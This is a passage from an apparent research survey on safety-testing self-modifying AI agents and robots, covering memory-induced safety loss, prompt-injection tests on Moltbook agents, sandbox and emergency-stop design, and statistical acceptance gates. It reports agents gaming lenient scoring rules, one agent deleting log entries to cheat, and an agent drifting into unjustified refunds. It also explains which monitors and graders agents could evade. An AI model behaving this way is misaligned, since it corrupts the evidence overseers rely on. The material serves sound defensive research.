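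The AgentNet cases show how an agent can learn the wrong lesson from success. In one, the stored history suggested that reassuring patients earned good ratings, and the agent advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Shao and colleagues wrote these histories by hand, so the 71.8% measures the effect of a misleading memory, not how often agents acquire one. They also saw the problem arise without a scripted history, in a simulation of 100 customer service conversations. The agent behaved steadily until about the sixtieth conversation, then began giving unjustified refunds. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund.

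In the first part of the tool tests, an agent wrote a tool for an ordinary job, such as unpacking an archive file, and was then given a similar job in which the file might be malicious. About half of the unsafe results came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest came from careless use of a sound tool. In the second part, agents had to decide whether to adopt popular software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. A simple instruction to check for danger raised one model's refusals from 7.28% to 69%, which means that much of the failure came from not checking.

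AFlow's result is the least obvious because its final workflow looks harmless. The workflow generates three answers to each programming request and combines them into one. This improves the code on ordinary tasks, but when requests were harmful, the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed a similar method of making several attempts and choosing between them, and its benchmarks contained no harmful requests that could have exposed the problem.

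Shao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the AgentNet and tool tests on eleven newer models. In the customer service cases, ten of the eleven went from almost no unsafe answers without the misleading memory to at least 90% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, with or without the memory. It still handled 40% of the sensitive tool tasks unsafely, so a model that resists one route to unsafe behaviour may not resist another.

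### An online community where safety did not fall

That report, published in February 2026 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also contains the clearest evidence on the other side. The researchers put agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's basic instructions in a text file the agent can edit. They read and wrote posts, and some rewrote their instructions in response.

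Liu and colleagues then gave four models one rewritten file from an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1. They attacked each model, before and after it received the file, with 30 web pages designed to trick it into actions such as giving away passwords. Some pages had instructions hidden in their code, and others were made to look like they came from a bank or a hospital.

| Model | Successful attacks with the original file | Successful attacks with the rewritten file |
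|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Liu and colleagues think this happened because of what the agents read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed safety awareness and 12 discussed attacks. An agent that spends two days reading warnings about scams may well write some of them into its instructions. Zhao and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, because adding memories of refusals to an agent's store limited the loss of safety. It also made the agent refuse more harmless tasks. The Moltbook test measured only successful attacks, so it could not show whether the rewritten file also led to more of these refusals.

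The agents also faced different pressures. SE-Agent and AFlow kept whatever helped them finish coding tasks, whereas no task score determined what the Moltbook agents wrote in their files. The attacks came from web pages rather than from the user. Most of Shao and colleagues' tests measured whether an agent refuses harmful requests from its user, and an agent may learn to distrust unfamiliar web pages without getting better at that.

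The experiment is also small. For two of the four models, the improvement is a single attack. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, a model that resists all 30 attacks could still fall for about one in ten. All four results depend on the same file, which three of the models had not written, and the researchers did not test changes stored elsewhere, such as in code or skills. The result is good evidence that self-modification does not always erode safety, but much weaker evidence about agents that keep changes because they raise a task score.

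### What to test again after each kind of change

These experiments suggest that the tests a candidate needs depend on which part of it changed. The pairing of parts with tests below is an inference from the failures described above, since none of the studies tested such a scheme as a whole.

| What changed | What to test again | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals and judgement on tasks that bring up the new entries, repeated as the memory grows | One well-rated mistake becomes a habit |
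| Tool or skill | The tool itself, and each kind of task that can call it | A sound tool used carelessly, or an unsafe step inside a useful skill |
| Program code or workflow | The whole agent's safety tests, and the logs and checks that those tests rely on | A harmless-looking step that favours dangerous answers, or missing evidence |
| Weights | Everything, including behaviour unrelated to the training | A slow loss of refusals |
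| Training or improvement procedure | The procedure, and several of the candidates it produces | A flaw that appears only in later versions |

Testing the changed part alone is not enough, because its effect depends on the rest of the agent. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the same skill-learning method, AutoSkill, led to harm in 14.7% of new-session tasks with one agent and 29.3% with another. Comparing a candidate with the original version as well as its parent also helps. If each night's training lowers the refusal rate by half a percentage point, no single comparison with the parent will look alarming, but after a month the rate will have fallen by about 15 points.

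An improved task score can't replace these tests. Most task benchmarks contain nothing that an agent should refuse, so an agent can lose all its caution without its score falling. Sometimes the gain and the harm have the same source, as with AFlow's combining step. Learning skills raised success on harmless tasks in 15 of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations and raised harm on malicious tasks in 17.

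Task scores can still help with safety. When Mao and colleagues filtered one agent's skills by usefulness alone, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 8%, and the agent completed more of its tasks. Checking the skills for danger, both when the agent saved them and when it used them, reduced harm to 4%, but the agent then completed 40.7% of its tasks instead of 53.3%. With a less strict version of the check, it completed 52%, and harm was 5.3%.

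Finding a fault also doesn't remove its effects. If an agent used a faulty skill to write three others, deleting the first leaves those three in place. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing skills derived from a faulty one, or on retesting an agent after it has resumed changing itself.

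## How a sandbox contains a modified agent and what each test stage adds

Testers have to run a modified agent to find out whether the change has made it unsafe, and the run itself can do damage. For example, a coding agent that is no longer cautious about deleting files may delete the testers' files. Testers therefore limit what the agent can reach before they start it, and relax the limits as they learn how it behaves.

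### Files, network, credentials and computing time

The innermost limits apply to the computer that runs the candidate. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents, classifies such sandboxes by where the boundary lies. Some share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, some use a programming language's runtime to confine the code, and others give each job a virtual machine with its own kernel. Containers, a common way to package and isolate software, share the kernel, so a kernel flaw affects every container on the machine, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. A virtual machine is usually slower to start, but a program that takes over its kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine.

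*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools, skills and memory. Each run starts in a fresh sandbox with a read-only root file system, no credentials and, by default, no network. A run that reaches its spending cap, normally $4, ends at its next call to the language model. Ganesan added the cap after one 40-minute run cost $7.15.

An agent sometimes needs a password or access key to do its job. In the Tracekit design, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder for the key. When the agent sends a request to an approved server, a program outside the virtual machine inserts the real key, and it removes the key from any reply. If the agent copies what it holds into a message to a stranger, it leaks only the placeholder. Each file the agent changes must also go through a check before it leaves the virtual machine.

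These limits work only if they cover every route out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if a skill can open an unrestricted command line or call a helper program outside the boundary. This is a particular problem with self-modified agents, because a recent edit may have added a tool that nobody has listed. Confining the whole agent is therefore safer than confining each known tool. It is also safer to give a candidate no more access than its parent had, whatever its new code requests.

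### Imitation tools

Some dangerous actions use tools that the agent is supposed to use. A warehouse agent has to send speed settings to robots, and a hospital agent may have to order drugs. Testers can replace the real tool with an imitation that accepts the same inputs and gives the same kind of reply, but only records the request. If the modified warehouse agent requests three metres per second in an aisle where people walk, the imitation replies that the setting is active and logs the request for the testers, but no robot speeds up.

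A convincing imitation of a tool has to record what the agent did. If the agent orders a drug and then asks for the patient's current orders, the new order should be on the list. ToolSandbox, a test environment, keeps track of such changes, but Singh and colleagues caution that an agent's success there does not show that it would be safe with real accounts, because the test never exercises the permission checks that protect them. An imitation tool can reveal that an agent attempts something dangerous, but not that the real system would block it.

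### Guards, force limits and emergency stops

Once a candidate controls a real machine, physical safeguards must limit the harm it can do. A guarded cell keeps people away from the moving parts. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires certain movable guards to have an interlock, a device that prevents dangerous movement until the guard is closed and stops the machine if the guard opens. If a person could reach the machine before it stops moving, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. Inside the cell, a force sensor can trip a relay that cuts motor power when a robot arm pushes too hard.

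The regulation also requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to have control systems that keep them within a defined task and movement space. Any machine's control system must also prevent changes to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine generates while learning. The warehouse agent could still look for a faster route but could not raise its own speed limit near people.

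An emergency stop is the last of these protections, and it is easy to build one that fails along with the software it is meant to stop. Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source framework in which separate programs exchange messages. A component called an executor decides when a program handles each incoming message. Suppose the executor handles one message at a time, the stop command is one of those messages, and the candidate's new planning routine takes two seconds to process a camera image. If a supervisor presses stop just after the routine begins, the command waits in the queue for two seconds. A robot driving at one metre per second travels another two metres in that time. The slow routine may well be why the supervisor pressed stop, in which case the same fault causes the emergency and delays the response. Singh and colleagues conclude that a stop waiting behind a blocked queue is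 not an independent physical boundary.

Giving the stop message priority would help in this example, but the stop would still depend on the same computer and on code the agent might edit. The agent could also delay the message without touching the stop code. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) reports that message timing depends on the executor together with the middleware, which carries messages between programs. *Latency Analysis of ROS2 Multi-Node Systems* (Kronauer, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2021) found that ROS 2 could add 50% to the delay of the lower-level communication it uses. Switching to a safer controller can be slow too, because the standard ROS 2 switching method includes steps that block the real-time control loop (*Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

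A better design cuts the power by a separate path. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50-kilogram rescue robot with stop buttons wired directly to the switches that power its motors, so the buttons work even if the microcontroller on the stop circuit fails. The robot also has a wireless stop, which does go through the microcontroller and cuts the power if the robot receives no signal from the handheld unit for 300 milliseconds. Losing the signal therefore stops the robot, whereas in the ROS 2 example a lost message would have let the robot carry on.

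Fabian and colleagues switched the wireless stop 1,000 times in each of five settings. The average delay was 8 milliseconds with a clear line of sight and 33 milliseconds through a stone wall. The longest delay, 268 milliseconds, occurred with only the slowest radio link switched on. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot would travel 40 centimetres in that time, or 45 centimetres during the 300 milliseconds of silence, before it began to slow down. Testers have to leave at least that much room around the robot.

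Cutting power can also create a hazard, for example if a gripper drops a box on someone's foot. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must not drop a piece it is holding, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, and emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

### The sandbox as a formula

Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox by eight components, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). Their example is a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm, on a hardware-in-the-loop stand.

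| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The robot's controller |
| E | Environment | A model of the warehouse, joined to a real gripper that handles a contained load |
| B | Boundary | A separate network and a guarded cell |
| C | Conditions the experimenter can vary | Positions of objects and added delays |
| M | Measurements | Contact force and the time of each command |
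| I | Means of intervention | A safety relay that trips if contact exceeds the permitted limits |
| A | Preserved evidence | The recordings, with the controller version and gripper calibration |
| R | Remaining risk | Contact with people and untested combinations of delays |

In one run, the experimenter might choose a situation from C in which a box is five centimetres out of place and there is a delay of 200 milliseconds. The controller U gets this situation from E and sends commands to the real gripper. M records the force and timing, and I cuts the power if the gripper presses too hard. The recordings go into A. If the calibration file is missing from A, the experimenter can't use the force readings to claim that contact was safe, even if the run went perfectly.

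The formula also helps testers keep a claim as narrow as its evidence. They might be able to say that controller version 41 stayed within the force limit in 500 runs on this stand, with delays of up to 200 milliseconds, but not that the robot is safe around pickers, because R still includes contact with people. Singh and colleagues allow a safety claim to be only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on.

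In an ordinary product, U stays the same unless an engineer changes it. A self-modifying agent could change U during a test, so that the results would come from two different versions. Testers should turn off self-editing during a test or treat each edit as a new candidate. They also have to stop U from changing the other components.

### What must stay outside the agent's reach

Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways a sandbox can fail. Harm can get out through the boundary, or someone can corrupt the environment, the test conditions, the measurements or the stored evidence. Corrupted evidence may cause no damage during the test, but it can lead a supervisor to release a dangerous version of the agent.

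The agent should not be able to reach the test cases. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), an outside program scored every saved version after the run, using held-out cases stored outside the agent's workspace. A test's name can also reveal information about the test. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) replaced the public names of test games with random labels because earlier versions of its setup had let agents see the names. A capable agent might still recognise a public game by playing it.

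The scoring rule and the logs need the same protection. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping both in read-only storage outside the sandbox. Ganesan's system has a "genome", which contains everything the agent may change about itself, and a protected "kernel", which contains the scoring programs, hidden tests, budget and version history. The kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its files.

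The kernel also records the agent's actions itself and never relies on the agent's account of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that cheated by removing log entries could not have done so if a program outside the agent had written the log. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, at every stage of an agent's work.

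Separating the grader from the agent is difficult because many graders have to run the agent's code or read its files. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) compares several frameworks that test coding agents by running their code. Only SplitBench's design prevents forged observations, interference between test cases and output crafted to mislead the grader. None of the frameworks fully prevents agents from misusing their legitimate access.

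The stop mechanism and the settings that determine when it triggers also belong outside the sandbox. An agent that can raise the force limit in the relay's configuration file can keep the stop from triggering without touching the relay.

A scoring rule can be flawed even if no agent has tampered with it. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient rules four times. In one case, a task to find planets crossing in front of stars gave unlimited credit for certain weak signals. An agent noted this in its notebook and submitted 240 single events and 39 pairs. In another run, an agent wrote a scoring rule that ranked solutions in reverse order, and none of the automatic checks caught it. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape the sandbox or read the hidden tests, but did not search the records systematically for any. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their reports before Ganesan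 found it in the scores, so reading an agent's notes is an easy extra check.

### One late command through six stages

Each test stage drops an assumption that made the previous stage easier to run. This produces new evidence but also allows new kinds of harm, so testers have to add a control before starting each stage. The table follows Singh and colleagues' sequence. Some of the controls are inferences from the harms listed beside them.

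| Stage | Assumption dropped | New evidence | New harm | Control to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | None yet; inputs are fixed | Error rates | Damage by code the candidate runs | Software limits and hidden answers |
| Simulation | Actions do not affect later inputs | Whole sequences of actions and results | False confidence in a wrong model | Comparison of the model with real measurements |
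| Software-in-the-loop | A simplified program can stand in for the real control software | Faults between programs | Commands or data leaking onto a real network | A separate network and test-only credentials |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Devices respond as the model predicts | Real timing and responses to faults | Broken equipment and injured testers | A guarded cell, interlocks and an independent stop |
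| Supervised field trial | The surroundings are as orderly as a laboratory | Incidents and interventions during real work | Injury to workers or the public, and loss of privacy | Restricted authority and a supervisor |
| Continuous monitoring | Conditions stay as they were in the trial | Gradual changes in behaviour | Lasting exposure of data, and harm while warnings go unanswered | Alarm limits, someone who must act on them, and limits on stored data |

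Suppose the warehouse agent has added a camera check that runs before each arm command. When a shelf is cluttered, the check delays the command by 200 milliseconds on the robot's own computer. The arm moves towards the shelf at one metre per second, and a brake command should stop it ten centimetres short.

In the **offline benchmark**, testers show the candidate recorded images and compare its commands with the correct ones. The brake command is correct, so the candidate gets full marks. The test doesn't time the commands, so it can't show that this one would have come too late.

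A **simulation** can also miss the delay if the simulated world pauses while the controller computes. If testers add a 200-millisecond delay, the arm travels 20 centimetres too far and stops 10 centimetres past the front of the shelf. This error is only recorded in a file, so it hurts nobody. The simulator could also cause an error itself, because simulators that are out of step with each other can introduce pauses or change the order of events. Testers therefore have to check the simulator's clock before they attribute an error to the candidate.

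In **software-in-the-loop** testing, the real ROS 2 programs now pass the commands, so the delay arises without anyone adding it. But the testers' desktop computer is faster than the robot's, so the camera check might take only 80 milliseconds. The simulated arm then stops two centimetres short of the shelf, and the candidate passes. Singh and colleagues warn that timing on a host computer does not establish how the device in the robot will behave. The real programs also bring a new danger. They use the same kinds of message as the warehouse robots, so a command intended for the simulated arm could reach a real one if someone has left a connection to the warehouse network open. Before running the candidate, testers can check for an open connection by trying to send harmless messages out of the sandbox.

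**Hardware-in-the-loop** testing uses the robot's own computer and a real arm. The check again takes 200 milliseconds, and the arm hits a dummy shelf in the guarded cell. The force sensor trips the relay, which cuts the power. The candidate makes the same mistake as in the simulation, but now it can break the wrist of a tester who has reached into the cell.

If an old command to extend the arm is still queued when power returns, the robot may carry it out as soon as the motors restart. Singh and colleagues therefore want testers to inject out-of-date commands at this stage, measure how fast the relay responds, and check that recovery does not silently restore the controller's authority. One remedy is to timestamp every command and have a separate device reject any that are too old.

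If the dummy shelf is too tidy to trigger the slow check, the fault will first appear in the **supervised field trial**. A supervisor who takes half a second to press the stop button can't prevent a collision that happens in a fifth of a second, but a speed limit can. At 0.2 metres per second, the arm travels only four centimetres during a delay of a fifth of a second, and it still stops short of the shelf. The log also has to record the supervisor's actions. Otherwise, if the supervisor nudges a box out of the way, the log could credit the robot with a successful fetch that depended on the supervisor's help.

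**Continuous monitoring** matters because the delay may change after the trial. Suppose the warehouse adds 30 robots to the same network six months later and the delay grows to 600 milliseconds. Even at the reduced speed, the arm travels 12 centimetres too far and hits the shelf. A monitor that tracks delays could raise an alarm when they pass 300 milliseconds, well before a collision. The alarm helps only if someone is responsible for slowing or withdrawing the robot when it sounds. The recordings needed for monitoring may also show how individual pickers work.

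Engineers still need the earlier stages after they reach the later ones. If nobody logged the queue, a field trial may show that the arm hit the shelf but not which program delayed the command. Engineers can repeat the same delay a thousand times in software to find the cause, but they can measure how quickly the relay cuts the power only in the hardware test.

### The cost of containment

A tight sandbox protects people partly by removing the conditions that make the real setting dangerous. Singh and colleagues' guarded cell keeps people away from the robot, so the supervisor can't use the tests to settle the main question of whether the robot may work beside people.

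A sandbox can also make a software agent more reliable than it would be outside. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a sandbox simplifies an agent's surroundings by removing irrelevant information and restricting dangerous actions. This is useful if the agent will always work there, but an agent that deletes the right file from a tidy test folder may choose badly among thousands of similar files on a hospital's server.

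Limits can also make a good candidate look bad. One of Ganesan's checking programs had a fixed two-gigabyte memory limit, which stopped it partway through evaluating a valid solution. Similarly, a candidate may fail only because it has no network access. Ganesan handles this by giving access according to the job. Agents that search the literature or audit a task have network access, while the agent that independently checks the final result does not.

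People may also avoid a sandbox that is too much trouble to use. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents don't use one. Some newer designs aim to be more convenient. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that adds about five milliseconds to a program's start and can undo the program's changes to files. It shares the computer's kernel, so it lacks the extra layer of isolation that a virtual machine provides, but a lighter sandbox may prevent more damage if people leave it on when they would turn a stricter one off.

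Testers can limit the loss of realism by choosing which restriction to relax first. A hospital agent could read copies of real records before it reads live ones, and draft orders for a doctor to approve before it sends any itself. The warehouse robot could be tested with a padded dummy that reaches across its arm before it works near a human picker. If testers relax one restriction at a time, they can usually tell which one exposed a new fault. Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together, such as a busy network and a cluttered shelf, so testers also have to try combinations while the arm is still in its cage.

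## Deciding whether a modified version may replace the old one

After the tests, an acceptance gate determines whether the candidate becomes the new parent. Many self-improving systems keep the candidate if it scores higher. But a higher score can be due to luck, and the candidate can still fail tasks that the parent handled. A more careful gate runs both versions from the same starting conditions and counts the cases the change fixed and the cases it broke. It then checks whether the difference could be due to chance, and repeats the comparison on held-out cases.

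Sharing starting conditions, as the household agent's overnight tests did, keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) gives a formula for how uncertain the measured difference is when two robots each face *n* starting configurations:

variance = 2 × [(1 − *s*) × *D* + *T*/*j*] / *n*

*D* is how much the configurations vary in difficulty, *T* is how much results vary when a robot repeats the same trial, *j* is the number of trials per configuration, and *s* is the share of configurations that both robots face. If both robots face all the same configurations, *s* is 1 and the *D* term disappears, leaving only the randomness of repeated trials.

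### Cases fixed and cases broken

In November 2026, Coelho and Solowjow at Siemens used such a test on a robot whose weights a language model had edited (*Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*). They worked with Pi0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements (a vision-language-action policy). One task was to hit a block with a hammer in a simulator. In 43% of runs the hammer swivelled in the gripper, the strike landed 2 to 4.5 centimetres off the block, and the robot froze.

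Coelho and Solowjow had Claude Opus 5.5 write new values directly into the policy's weights, a technique called weight-space programming, instead of collecting more examples and retraining the policy as engineers normally would. The language model could run the policy, see which neurons were active and test its edits, but it could not train the network. It found a pattern of activity that marked the stuck state and rewired two almost unused neurons so that this pattern triggered a nudge towards the block. The edit changed about 6,000 of the policy's 3.35 billion parameters. The first three versions had little effect or caused new misses. The researchers locked the fourth version and compared it with the original policy on 200 new scenes.

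| | Edited policy succeeds | Edited policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy succeeds | 100 | 13 |
| Original policy fails | 41 | 46 |

Success rose from 56.5% to 70.5%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 54 scenes where the outcome changed, because the other 146 favour neither version. If the edit made no difference, each changed scene would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact test gives the probability that 54 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 41 to 13:

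*p* = 2 × [C(54, 0) + C(54, 1) + … + C(54, 13)] / 2⁵⁴ ≈ 0.00018

C(54, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* scenes out of 54. A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 5,700 tests, so the edit almost certainly helped. Coelho and Solowjow also reversed the edit, which moved the hammer the wrong way and removed the gain.

### When a significant gain is not good enough

The edited policy also failed in 13 (11.5%) of the 113 scenes that the original had handled. The three edits that clearly worked differed greatly in how often they caused such failures.

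| Task | New scenes | Success before | Success after | Fixed | Broken | Earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 | 11.5% |
| Press a bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Put objects in a basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 | 10.8% |

McNemar's test gives a fixed case and a broken case the same weight. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a missed strike hurts no one. Suppose instead that in the 41 fixed cases the warehouse robot used to stop and wait for help, and in the 13 broken cases it now hits a picker's hand. The *p*-value is still 0.00018. But the edit does more harm than good if breaking a case is more than 41/13, or about 3.2, times as bad as fixing one is good, and a broken wrist is far more than 3.2 times as bad as a short wait.

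If instead every failure injured someone, the parent would injure people in 87 of the 200 cases and the candidate in 59, so rejecting the candidate for its 13 regressions would lead to injuries in 28 more cases. The candidate would be the better version, but neither should work near people.

The rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) accepts a change only if the measured gain reaches a minimum and the measured regression stays under a cap. A cap on average regression could still allow a change that causes rare injuries, so dangerous cases need their own limit, which may be zero. Even finding no regressions among 113 earlier successes would rule out only regression rates above about 2.7%, by the 3/*n* rule.

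Changes that fix one thing and break another seem to be common. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a gate that replays old cases before an agent may keep a change to its own behaviour. Of the 383 changes the gate rejected after replay, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made protected behaviour worse. Testing only the original failure would have let all 211 through. Each check covered at most two protected cases, so the gate probably missed other conflicts.

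### Outcomes that change without an edit

The edit may not have caused all 13 of the broken hammer scenes. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) tested another version of the same policy in a different simulator. When they reran unchanged weights from the same starting conditions, about a third of the outcomes flipped. On one task, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes on one run and 8 of the same 16 on the next. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.03 for that drop, which many researchers would call significant, even though the weights were identical. In another comparison, of 240 episodes, 37 went from failure to success and 37 from success to failure after an edit to a single weight.

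In the hammer test, 27% of the scenes changed outcome, no more than Abbas and Seraj saw from reruns alone. McNemar's test still works, because random flips go both ways about equally and would very rarely split 41 to 13. But the 11.5% loss may include ordinary variation as well as damage from the edit. To separate them, testers can run the parent twice and subtract the share of its first-run successes that fail on the second run. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) uses this correction and calls the rerun a placebo.

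How much repeated runs differ depends on the setup. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, three runs of one policy disagreed on 39% to 60% of starting conditions because the policy chose its movements partly at random. When the researchers also fixed the random numbers, all 100 repeated cases agreed. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), on another simulated benchmark, 283 of 293 reruns were bit-for-bit identical. Fixing the random numbers makes a test easier to repeat, but a robot that acts partly at random on the warehouse floor also needs a test with the randomness left in.

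Variation also determines how many cases a test needs. If the two versions' results differ in about 30% of pairs, Abbas and Seraj calculate that the smallest change a test can reliably detect is about 27 percentage points with 32 pairs, 19 with 64, 14 with 128, and 10 with 256. Physical tests are often much smaller. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that two blocks of ten trials on a real arm must differ by about six successes before the difference can be distinguished from chance.

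Testers shouldn't dismiss a broken case just because it might be random. If the arm sometimes hits a hand from a given starting position, they need to run both versions from that position many times to find out how often each one does it.

### Edits that stayed local and edits that failed

A weight edit can affect anything the network does, but the network's structure limits what some edits can affect. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes a robot that could turn on a stove when told to in the usual words, but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". GPT-6 Astra edited 65 rows of the table that converts pieces of words into numbers, bringing the numbers for unfamiliar words closer to those for familiar ones such as "stove".

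On 765 held-out instructions, success rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit fixed 48 cases and broke 4, all among the 335 instructions that contained an edited word piece. The other 430 outcomes did not change because the policy never reads the edited rows for those instructions, so the same images and random numbers lead to the same movements. Testers can therefore concentrate their regression tests on instructions that use the edited pieces. This guarantee of unchanged behavior does not cover new uses of those pieces; for example, a word that safely means "stove" in one kitchen may mean something else in another.

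Abbas and Seraj's best edit was much broader, changing 13.4% of the policy's stored values. Their robot often dropped a cube after misreading the instruction "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". They found a clearer wording that worked and wrote its effect into the weights. The edit fixed 81 held-out cases and broke 2, raising successes from 27 to 106 of 128. It also helped with two other tasks and did no detectable harm on the remaining 13. But they tested each of those 13 with only 16 or 32 pairs, too few to reveal a loss of, say, ten points.

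They also gave one task each to seven Claude Opus editors, who could not see each other's work or the held-out cases. Three editors submitted an edit, and four concluded that the original policy was better than anything they had built. Only one edit passed held-out scoring. It raised success on the cube and banana task from 11 to 27 of 64, fixing 22 cases and breaking 6. An edit for picking up eyeglasses had raised success from 12 to 18 of 32 in practice runs, but its held-out gain, from 18 to 27 of 64, could have been chance.

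The stacking editor later got more time and made a new edit to stop its robot from closing the gripper on empty air. The edit cut these errors from 73 to 5 in practice, but the number of finished stacks hardly changed because the robot still couldn't place the third cube. An agent that checked only for the targeted error would have reported a success.

The editors in these studies were often cautious. In 13 further sessions on other robot problems, Zhang and colleagues' editor withdrew or declined 12 of its own final edits. This restraint is useful but can't replace an outside gate, since the one edit it kept showed no significant gain on held-out cases.

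Held-out cases can also share a flaw with the practice cases. Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, had Claude Opus 5.5 edit a small model that answers questions about images. On mathematics, about two thirds of the model's answers ran into a length limit, so Claude made the answers shorter. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on practice questions set aside for checking. On a private test with harder questions, it fell from 24.8% to 17.1%, because the shorter answers left out reasoning the model needed. The questions set aside came from the same source as the rest of the practice set, so shortening the answers raised scores on both.

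### A gate inside a self-improving robot

The studies above judged one edit at a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, put a gate inside a loop that changed a robot's weights round after round. The policy had 7 billion parameters and controlled a simulated arm in two sets of ten tasks, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial. It began with a success rate of about 60%. Each round had four steps:

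1. **Propose training programs.** A program sets such things as the learning rate and which attempts to learn from. In some runs, Claude Sonnet read the records of earlier rounds and proposed a new program to try alongside the current one.
2. **Practise and train.** Starting from the parent's weights, each candidate tried scenes several times while the simulator marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The candidate then trained on the results. It did this three times, using its newest weights to generate each batch of practice.
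3. **Compare.** The parent and all candidates ran on the same 200 new scenes, 20 for each task.
4. **Select.** The best candidate and its program replaced the parent if the candidate scored at least as high. Otherwise the parent stayed.

At a success rate near 60%, a score from 200 episodes has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between a candidate and its parent varied by about 3.4 points even when the training program had not changed. If these errors follow a bell curve, a candidate that is really 3.4 points worse will score at least as high as its parent, and so pass, about one time in six.

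To see what the gate contributed, Wang and colleagues used a poor training program that only copied the policy's own successful attempts. They ran six rounds with and without the gate, three times for each set of tasks. They then tested the final policies on the benchmark's 500 official scenes and on 1,000 new ones.

| Final test | Success with the gate | Success without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, official scenes | 57.4% | 43.8% |
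| LIBERO-Goal, fresh scenes | 59.2% | 43.7% |
| LIBERO-Spatial, official scenes | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| LIBERO-Spatial, fresh scenes | 60.8% | 52.4% |

Some other runs without the gate collapsed, one to 5.5% on LIBERO-Goal and another to 1.2% on LIBERO-Spatial, where the matching run with the gate kept 55.1%. A bad update does lasting damage in such a loop because the worse policy generates the next round's practice.

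The gate kept the robot close to its starting level but did not make the poor program work. With a better program and twelve rounds, success on fresh scenes rose by 3.5 points on LIBERO-Goal and 7.4 on LIBERO-Spatial. Letting Claude Sonnet change the poor program also raised success on fresh scenes, by 4.3 and 3.6 points respectively.

Passing the gate did not guarantee a better result. In one LIBERO-Spatial run, the language model kept the poor method but changed how often the robot practised each task, and later tripled the learning rate. The candidate with the higher learning rate scored 68.0% at the gate, while its rival scored 62.5%. Yet the run's final policy scored 4.8 points lower on the official scenes than that of a matching run whose program never changed. On fresh scenes, the two runs scored almost the same.

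The choice of test scenes can matter even more than this. Wang and colleagues examined a published policy that other researchers had trained and tested on the same 50 official scenes per task. It scored 87.4% on those scenes but 76.0% on fresh ones. Before that training, it had scored 14.6% on the official scenes and 20.0% on fresh ones, so the official scenes were originally harder. The training therefore raised its score by 16.8 points more on the official scenes than on fresh ones, a difference of about a fifth of the reported score.

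The gate score can also stay steady while the loop is failing. In one extended run, success in practice fell from 58% to 32% and then to 10%, while the retained policy still scored about 65% at the gate. The gate had kept a good policy, but the loop had almost stopped producing better ones. Wang and colleagues decided after seeing the data to exclude this run from a comparison with conventional training. The other two runs finished 7.6 points ahead, but the exclusion probably inflates that lead.

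### The best of 100 equal candidates

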